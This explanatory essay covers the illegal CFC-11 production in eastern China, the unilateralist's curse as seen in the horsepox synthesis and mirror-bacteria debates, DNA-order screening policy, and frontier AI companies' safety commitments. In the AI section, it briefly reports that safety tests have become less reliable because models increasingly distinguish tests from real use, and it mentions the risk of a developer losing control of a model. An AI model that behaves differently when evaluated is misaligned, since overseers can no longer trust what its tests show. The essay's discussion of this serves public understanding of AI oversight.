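The same models suggested that changes in the winds explained part of the slowdown, so the true increase may have been only half as large as first estimated. Leaking foam was unlikely to explain the rest, because the share of stored CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolished buildings would also have released CFC-11 first in the rich countries that used most of it in the 1970s, yet American emissions were falling. The most likely explanation was therefore unreported new production.

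### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which province emissions came from. An international team led by Matt Rigby and Sunyoung Park used two closer stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan. When the wind blows from an industrial area, concentrations of the gases emitted there jump above their usual level at the station. After 2012, the jumps in CFC-11 became larger.

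The researchers explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that they used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution travel. Such a model can estimate how much a tonne released in a particular place would raise the reading at each station, hour by hour. The researchers then looked for the map of emissions that best reproduced the actual readings.

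The team estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. This increase was roughly half of the global rise, though both numbers are so uncertain that the true share could be much higher or lower. Most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The team found no significant increase in the other places where stations could have detected one. Large parts of the world had no suitable station, so nobody knows where the rest came from.

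### Why factories used a banned gas

Atmospheric measurements show roughly where a gas came from and how much there was, but not who released it or why. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says the study could not determine which industries were responsible. It points to earlier reports by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, about Chinese foam makers.

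The EIA's investigators contacted foam companies in 2018, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, confirmed that they used CFC-11. The main reason was that it was cheaper than the usual legal alternative, HCFC-141b. HCFC-141b also damages the ozone layer, though less, and the treaty had begun to limit it in developing countries in 2013. That limit may have made the banned gas more attractive, and the timing fits the rise in emissions.

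These companies were reckless if they knew of the ban, but some small users may not have known. One refrigerator maker in Shandong told the New York Times that nobody had warned him until the previous year that the gas harmed the atmosphere, and that nobody had come to check. He had an obvious reason to claim ignorance, but he could not have credibly claimed it if an inspector had visited.

The companies' admissions and the atmospheric evidence together make a strong case that illegal foam production caused much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. The companies had little reason to confess to something they weren't doing, and the scientists who gathered the atmospheric evidence didn't need to rely on the EIA. However, the EIA is a campaign group, and its sample of companies can't show how common the practice was.

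### China's crackdown and the fall in emissions

China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings. It also agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties for companies caught making CFC-11, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants.

NOAA (2021), the American weather and oceans agency where Montzka worked, reported that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The table shows this fall alongside the much larger earlier one.

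| Period | Estimated global emissions of CFC-11, tonnes a year | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s peak | about 350,000 | 100% |
| 2002–2012 | 54,000 | 15% |
| 2014–2016 | 67,000 | 19% |
| 2018 | about 70,000 | 20% |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 15% |

CFC-11 emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less per year than in 2014–2017. This drop explains about 60 per cent of the global decline, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*, and the researchers could not determine where the rest occurred.

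The Chinese crackdown probably caused much of this fall in emissions. Emissions dropped within about a year of the first publication, and the largest identified drop was in the same region as the largest identified rise. Foam makers may also have stopped using CFC-11 because the publicity frightened them or because buyers began to ask questions, and nobody can separate these effects from those of the inspections. Much of the evidence that emissions fell comes from monitoring stations in other countries, so it doesn't depend on the Chinese government's word, and few other remedies for dangerous technologies have been independently checked in this way.

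The fall in China's emissions of CFC-12, another banned CFC, is some evidence that the phase-out worked, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*. China had been a large producer of CFCs, and most of its industry gave them up.

### How far the violation set back recovery

The extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year equalled 3.7 per cent of annual emissions at their late-1980s peak, or less than 2 per cent if changes in the winds explain half of the apparent rise. Before the violation, the world had cut its annual emissions by almost 300,000 tonnes, so the offenders cancelled about 4 per cent of that reduction. Their extra emissions over six years came to 78,000 tonnes, less than the world released in three months at the peak.

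This is to be expected in a summed-effort problem, where the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's actions. The responsible majority had made most of the cuts in emissions by changing products and closing production lines. A workshop that made 1,000 tonnes a year and let all of it escape would have added emissions equal to only 0.3 per cent of the old peak. At Bhopal, by contrast, about 40 tonnes of gas from one tank killed thousands of people.

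CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for decades, so even small yearly emissions add up. EFCTC, a European trade body for fluorocarbon producers, argued that the extra emissions added about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery even if they continued. According to Technology Networks' *Emissions of an ozone destroying chemical are rising again*, Montzka expected minor damage if somebody soon found and stopped the source, but substantial delays in recovery otherwise.

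If factories had released an extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year for fifty years, roughly 430,000 tonnes would have been in the air at the end. Offsetting that much would take about four more years at the rate chlorine in the lower atmosphere was declining between 2008 and 2013. That delay would not be a disaster, but everyone on Earth would have slightly less protection from ultraviolet light in the meantime so that a few companies could save money on foam. Other factories might also have copied them if nobody had objected.

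The full effect of the illegal production is still uncertain because most of the CFC-11 in new foam escapes only later. By the beginning of 2020, the factories had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the amount stored in products. If all of it leaks, it will equal between three months and two years of emissions at the old peak. The range is wide because nobody knows how much the factories produced. Chinese inspectors never publicly accounted for anything close to these amounts.

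Scientists took about five years to notice the violation and publish their findings. That was fast enough to limit the harm from CFC-11, but it would be far too slow for a contagious disease or a stolen nuclear weapon, even if detection worked equally well.

### Gaps in monitoring and emissions that the treaty allows

Scientists found the CFC-11 partly by luck, because the offenders were upwind of two good monitoring stations. An illegal factory in a region without such a station could still affect the global total, but researchers might be unable to say which government should act. Campaigners at the treaty members' meeting in Kigali in November 2026 still listed regional monitoring gaps and illegal trade among their priorities, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

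Some emissions of other gases remain hard to explain. In 2023, researchers led by Luke Western reported that atmospheric levels of five less common CFCs had risen between 2010 and 2020. Three of them probably escape when factories make newer refrigerants, but the sources of the other two were unknown. The amounts were small. KT Press also notes an unexplained gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture that doesn't destroy ozone but is a powerful greenhouse gas. The 2016 Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to gases of this kind, so false or mistaken reports about them now matter for the climate.

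An exemption in the treaty may do more damage to the ozone layer than the illegal CFC-11 did. It lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, or ingredients for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that governments allowed this because they assumed only 0.5 per cent of the material would escape. The researchers project losses of 3.6 per cent from 2024 to 2100 if nothing changes. Those losses could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

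The companies responsible may be obeying every rule. When harm depends on total emissions, small leaks from many lawful factories can do more damage than a few companies breaking the law, and catching offenders won't reduce those leaks. Governments would have to tighten the exemption or require better equipment.

### The ozone layer in 2026

The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone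 Depletion* (2026).

The Antarctic ozone hole was unusually small in 2025 and then the largest in a decade in 2026. Scientists attribute its size in 2026 to the weather, as an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. The hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its largest. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, said in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with as much ozone-depleting gas in the air as in 2000. The same report puts recovery in the 2070s, a little later than the 2022 assessment did.

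Financial support for poorer countries is shrinking. At the November meeting in Kigali, governments agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is 28 per cent less than the record $965 million for the previous three years, and well below the $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion the EIA estimated the work would require. The fund helps pay for replacing old equipment and for the licensing systems countries use to control imports. If it runs short, more factories and repair shops will have to choose, as the Chinese foam makers did, between a cheap banned gas and a more expensive legal one.

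## Scientists who act alone and the screening of DNA orders

The Chinese foam makers broke a treaty to save money, but a scientist can put far more people at risk while trying to help them and without breaking any rule. In one hypothetical case, a team working on an HIV vaccine accidentally makes a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of the team think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, because somebody could turn it into a weapon. One member thinks publication would help others prepare a defence. He mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

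*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this imaginary case to introduce the unilateralist's curse. When each of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

### How the curse works

Suppose that N people could each take a step that would in fact do harm. Each of them estimates its value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If p is the probability that any one of them wrongly judges the step to be good, the probability that at least one of them does so is

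1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is 0.1, the chance that somebody takes the harmful step is 10 per cent if only one person is able to act, 41 per cent if five are, and 88 per cent if twenty are. The twenty are no more careless or selfish than the one, and they underestimate the step's value as often as they overestimate it. The average of their estimates will probably be close to the truth. But the highest estimate is usually too high, more so in a larger group, and the person who made it is the one who acts. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the most.

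Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently, but scientists who trained together and read the same journals often make the same ones. If all twenty always made the same mistake, the chance of harm would stay at 10 per cent, so for a real group of twenty it is probably between 10 and 88 per cent.

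People can also learn from one another's caution. Suppose that a step is as likely to be good as harmful, and that each of five scientists judges such steps correctly nine times out of ten. One of them thinks the step is good, then finds that the other four have independently judged it harmful. The odds are now 729 to 1 that he is wrong. He may feel as sure as before, which is why the curse is hard for him to notice.

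### The principle of conformity

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity": when others could also act alone, someone acting for the common good should become less willing to act, by just enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. The obvious first step is to talk to the others, but colleagues may still disagree after hearing all the evidence. In the HIV case, talking is also risky because the danger comes from more people learning of the discovery.

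A scientist who can't consult anyone can require a stronger case before acting. In one worked example, estimates of an action's value are typically off by about 1 unit. If only one person could act, that person should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, for an estimate above 1.

Scientists can also leave the decision to a law, a committee or a vote, and still say they disagree with it. If five people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of erring, and any one of them can act alone, the risk is 41 per cent. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would reduce it to 10 per cent, and a majority vote would reduce it to less than 1 per cent.

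Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem by making good steps too easy to block. If any one of five people can block a good step, and each wrongly rejects it one time in ten, the group will block it 41 per cent of the time. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention face this problem because they can agree on inspections only by consensus.

Biologists once did roughly what the principle recommends. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed whether it was safe. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

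The result of a vote depends on who takes part. People able to carry out a risky experiment have usually spent years learning how, and those who thought it a bad idea may have left the field. A vote among specialists therefore leans towards going ahead, and the people an accident would harm have no say.

### Lone dissenters who were right

The same three philosophers concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access presumably thought that leaking was wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

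An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), more frankly calls it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. It offers possible explanations for the historical record. People may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the rest. Humanity may have made one large, reckless bet on science and been lucky. Or past scholars may have deferred to authority so much that the curse usefully counteracted this.

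The last two explanations lead to different advice. If past dissenters were merely lucky, scientists should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, adopting the principle could do harm in any field where people are still too deferential. The 2016 paper suggests that this is probably not true of modern science, because it rewards originality.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that conformity is still the greater problem. Its heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Groups already punish dissenters in many ways, so the essay argues that a general rule of deference would be another obstacle to progress. It adds that where caution matters, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers, and altruists who act alone are a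 minor factor.

The unilateralist's curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about the facts, so some of these examples don't bear on it. Tubman, for instance, did not share a goal with slaveholders. Semmelweis is a better example, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But he could try handwashing in one clinic and stop if it failed. Dissent carries little risk when the dissenter can test an idea on a small scale and take it back, but nobody can take back a published method for making a virus.

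Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions often keep the curse under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it might have side effects, because a long series of trials will test for them. The market similarly relies on entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people expect to fail. Armstrong makes exceptions for rare but enormous disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. For example, the reviewers of research that gives flu viruses dangerous new abilities were often scientists with much the same priorities as the researchers.

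His view sensibly limits when the curse applies. A scientist can safely back an unpopular idea if somebody else will catch any mistake before it does much damage. Otherwise the scientist's own judgement is the last safeguard, and the formula shows how unreliable that judgement is when many people are in the same position.

### The scientists who rebuilt horsepox

In July 2017 the journal Science reported that virologists at the University of Alberta had used mail-order DNA to rebuild horsepox, a virus that many experts thought extinct. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox.

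Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Since its eradication, only two laboratories have officially kept the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, and any research on it needs permission from a World Health Organization (WHO) committee. Hardly anyone is vaccinated now. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publishing the horsepox work made it easier to create smallpox from scratch and so get around these restrictions.

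The researchers, Ryan Noyce and David Evans, wanted a better vaccine. Historical and genetic evidence suggested that the first smallpox vaccines had come from horses, so horsepox might still protect people. Building the virus would also leave their sponsor, the American drug company Tonix Pharmaceuticals, free to sell the result. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) add that such methods could lead to cancer treatments and malaria vaccines. They thought talented scientists did not need their paper as a blueprint, and that no one without advanced training and good facilities could do the work. They argue that attempts to hold back technology always fail, so governments should control dangerous viruses rather than the methods.

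Their argument about who could use the paper leaves out competent virologists who would save months of trial and error by following a published example. Experts disagreed about how much the paper would help such virologists. Drew Endy, a bioengineer who sat on the WHO committee, said it contained things he would not have known how to do, while some virologists saw no great advance.

The critics also doubted the benefits. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, pointed out that safer smallpox vaccines already existed. The United States had 24 million doses of one in stock and had just agreed to buy up to 132 million more. Developing another vaccine and building a factory to make it would cost between $750 million and $1.75 billion, and the US government, the only buyer large enough to make that worthwhile, had said it did not want a new type.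 According to Inglesby, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have shared a horsepox sample it already had, so nobody needed to build the virus.

The researchers had also wanted to show that such a virus could be built. Inglesby replied that this reasoning could justify almost any dangerous experiment, since each would create a new risk to prove it exists.

Several organisations had a chance to intervene.

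| Who | What they could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tonix Pharmaceuticals | Refuse to pay | Funded the work |
| University of Alberta | Refuse permission | Its biosafety officers approved the work |
| Canadian federal agencies | Advise, and enforce biosafety law | Four of them reviewed the paper at the researchers' request |
| The DNA supplier | Refuse the order | Supplied the DNA |
| WHO's smallpox committee | Approve or refuse work on smallpox itself, but not horsepox | Learned of the experiment after it was finished |
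| The journal PLOS ONE | Refuse to publish | Published in January 2018, after an internal committee reviewed the paper |

Noyce and Evans took legal advice, obtained every approval their institution required and had told WHO about their research interests. But no reviewer had to decide whether the world would be safer without the experiment. Biosafety officers, for example, ask whether a virus could infect laboratory staff or people nearby, whereas the main danger of this experiment came from the information it produced. Evans told WHO that the authorities might not have fully appreciated the significance of the work.

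Horsepox only partly fits the model of the unilateralist's curse, which assumes that everyone acts for the common good, because Tonix hoped to make money. The model fits the publication stage better. Several people wrote to the publisher asking it to reject the paper, but as Inglesby observed, one journal's refusal achieves little if another is willing to publish. If ten journals each independently had a 10 per cent chance of accepting such a paper, the chance that at least one would publish it is about 65 per cent. Inglesby therefore wanted special review before an experiment is approved or funded, with experts in public health and ethics taking part as well as scientists.

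There is no public sign that anyone has used the paper to make smallpox. That is reassuring about the first few years, but the paper will remain available as equipment improves and more people learn the skills.

### The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in Science about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

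The scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try to build one, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Some of the 38 had worked towards making mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project. Her agreement mattered more than an outside critic's because she was one of the few people who might have gone ahead with the work.

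Agreement was also easier to reach than it would have been over horsepox. No company had a mirror bacterium to sell, nobody had finished results awaiting publication, and researchers could get most of the expected benefits from mirror molecules alone. They therefore had much less to lose by giving up a distant project than they would have had by withdrawing a completed paper.

The American government has since adopted part of the request. In July 2026 it published a policy that prohibits several kinds of dangerous biological research, and Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms. But Jones Day (2026), a law firm, explains that the policy works by limiting federal funding and that its text calls for a new law to stop such research nationwide. An experiment like the horsepox one, which a private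 company funded and a foreign university carried out, could therefore still fall outside the policy.

It is too early to say whether the appeal has worked, because the signatories estimate that nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now even without it. The appeal will be tested when the work gets easier and some scientists who never signed are able to do it.

### DNA suppliers as a chokepoint

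Appealing to scientists' consciences does not stop someone who wants to start an epidemic, but that person might still need to buy DNA. Researchers design a sequence on a computer and order it from a company for delivery to their laboratory, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes. Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies are large American suppliers, and GenScript has large operations in China. About 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

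A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the material. It can then ship the order, delay it while somebody investigates, or refuse it.

These checks work best against outsiders. Aum Shinrikyo seems to have avoided legitimate microbe suppliers for fear of being traced, and a screened DNA order leaves the same kind of trail. But customer checks would not have stopped Evans, a well-known professor at a reputable university, and they would not stop a trusted scientist who secretly meant harm.

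Many companies already screen DNA orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, use a shared procedure to screen sequences and customers, according to *Sequence Screening*, a statement by one member, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says that many leading American firms already meet the standards in a proposed law.

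Screening costs money, however. A careful company pays for software and for experts to examine suspicious orders. Its customers sometimes have to wait, and it occasionally turns away a sale. A careless competitor avoids these expenses and delays, so it can charge less and deliver sooner. If a pandemic resulted, everybody would be harmed, and the company that sold the DNA would suffer hardly any of the total harm. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market, so that their rivals would have to pay for screening too. A voluntary code is a poor substitute because careless companies can stay out or join without improving, as some chemical companies did with Responsible Care.

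The unilateralist's curse also applies to DNA suppliers, because a buyer needs only one of them to accept a dangerous order. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set targets for 2030 under which more than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen and 90 per cent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screened orders and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous one. A supplier chosen at random would then catch the order 72 per cent of the time, and someone who could try three suppliers would have a 63 per cent chance of finding one that let it through. If the first refusal led the police to stop him, his chance would fall to 28 per cent. A supplier that reports the orders it refuses therefore helps to stop buyers from getting them filled elsewhere.

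Tests have found gaps in the screening of DNA orders, and in one case the screening companies issued fixes before the researchers published, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

### From voluntary guidance to conditions on funding

The US government began by issuing voluntary guidance. In November 2009 the Department of Health and Human Services published a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), meant to keep people with bad intentions from exploiting commercial DNA synthesis. In 2023 the department replaced it with *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which was also voluntary but covered RNA as well as DNA and included advice for customers.

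The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from OSTP, the White House science office, said that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement, which was due within months but came more than a year late. ChinaTalk reports that in June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies joined biosecurity experts in calling for compulsory screening, partly because AI could make it easier to design dangerous pathogens.

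The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, use screening software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also send test orders to see whether the checks work. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

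Two of these changes deal with weaknesses in the older rules. Suppliers used to certify themselves, much as members of Responsible Care graded their own progress, but NIST will now test them. The screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a refusal is more likely to lead to an investigation.

The penalties fall mainly on buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories order, much as nuclear companies did to watch one another.

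But the policy does not reach privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, who can still buy from any supplier. A person planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen every order, because one procedure is simpler than two, but those with only private customers have little reason to start. NIST's duties also depend on funding, and Endy doubts that it will get enough money for so much work in so short a time, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. A later president could change the policy without asking Congress.

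A law would be harder to undo and could cover everyone. On 29 January 2026 the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Members of both parties have also introduced a bill in the House. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined version early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

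Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers and their customers to carry out similar checks. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve before it becomes law. Unlike the American policy, the European rules would also cover private buyers.

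When screening rules are national, a customer refused in one country can try a supplier in another. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign companies that want American customers would have to adopt them. This is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only at home would not have this incentive. ChinaTalk therefore wants screening on the agenda when American and Chinese officials meet to discuss AI.

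### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Screening by suppliers works only while people have to order DNA from them. Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. They save researchers days of waiting and let companies keep their designs secret. Noyce and Evans pointed to these machines in 2018 when they warned that screening by suppliers might not be enough. They also calculated that the cost of making genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years.

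Regulators can move the check from the supplier to the machine. The 2023 guidance recommended that manufacturers verify who is buying a machine and identify dangerous sequences before it makes them, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the American health department. Under the stricter November 2026 policy, a machine that a federally funded laboratory buys must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, and it may work offline only under conditions that NIST has checked.

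Building screening into DNA synthesizers could preserve much of the chokepoint, because far fewer companies make the machines than use them. But an owner has private access to the machine for years and may be able to alter it, whereas a customer can't alter a supplier's computers. Inspectors would also have to keep track of many machines across many sites. These safeguards resemble the coded locks on nuclear weapons, except that the machine's owner may be the person the lock is meant to stop.

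Older machines are a more immediate problem. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Science that the policy covers only new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require it. Each year of delay adds more unprotected machines, which is a good reason to set rules while they are still fairly uncommon.

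It will be hard to tell whether screening prevents attacks, because attempts at biological terrorism are rare and a person whom screening discourages leaves no record. NIST can at least use test orders to measure how often suppliers catch a dangerous request. Gronvall supports screening but regards it as one measure among many, since people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in an epidemic whether it began with an attack, an accident or an infected animal.

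## Voluntary commitments, laws and open models in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build them. Most of these companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who wants help with an attack can try another company's model, just as a buyer refused by one DNA supplier can try another. If one company does less to prevent misuse, how much the other companies' refusals still protect the public depends on the kind of harm.

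Ordinary users don't seek out models that lack safeguards, so if companies with 90 per cent of the users add a protection against careless mistakes, they protect about 90 per cent of the careless users. A malicious user will look for a model that helps him. If the remaining companies' models are good enough for his purpose, the other companies' safeguards delay him only as long as it takes to switch.

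A company can also lose control of its own model. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then 4.9 per cent. If four of them cut their risk to 0.1 per cent, that chance falls to 1.4 per cent, even though the fifth does nothing. But some of this benefit is lost if customers move to the fifth company because it releases new models sooner.

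In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts rated competition between developers or states among the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, if organisations carried on as usual. These estimates are opinions, and a loss of $100 billion is far less severe than a million deaths.

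### What the main developers have promised

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A framework describes how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, for instance by testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if it finds them. Several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

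The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has independent experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. Its December 2025 assessment covered eight companies and described their practices as "far short of emerging global standards" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, 2025). The institute did welcome survey responses from five leading companies (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025).

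The next edition, in July 2026, covered nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity as a whole, such as losing control of a system more capable than its makers.

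The companies near the top also have gaps. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

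These grades measure what companies publish and tell the reviewers, so a company that doesn't disclose its good practices loses marks, and one that writes impressive documents may gain them. Mistral objected that the index does not suit its approach of publishing models for others to use and modify. The grades are better evidence of how openly each company commits itself than of how likely it is to cause a disaster. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a less partisan source, also concludes that responsible practice is growing more slowly than the use of AI.

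### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Other companies wrote their own frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them.

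Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the earlier promise to pause dangerous AI development. The policy's stated reason, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer keep up their work on safety. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

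Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and provides for outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a fixed trigger to more flexible responses. By 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

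The company's argument is sound if others would quickly replace a careful developer that stopped and the loss of its research would matter. The argument is also very convenient, since every developer can see itself as the responsible one that has to stay in front. If they all reason this way, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer that everyone did. A promise to stop if the others also stop would fit the argument better than no promise, because it would not put a company at a competitive disadvantage and would give rivals a reason to match it.

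In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to bringing in outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed the essay. None of the three companies committed to slowing down by a specific amount.

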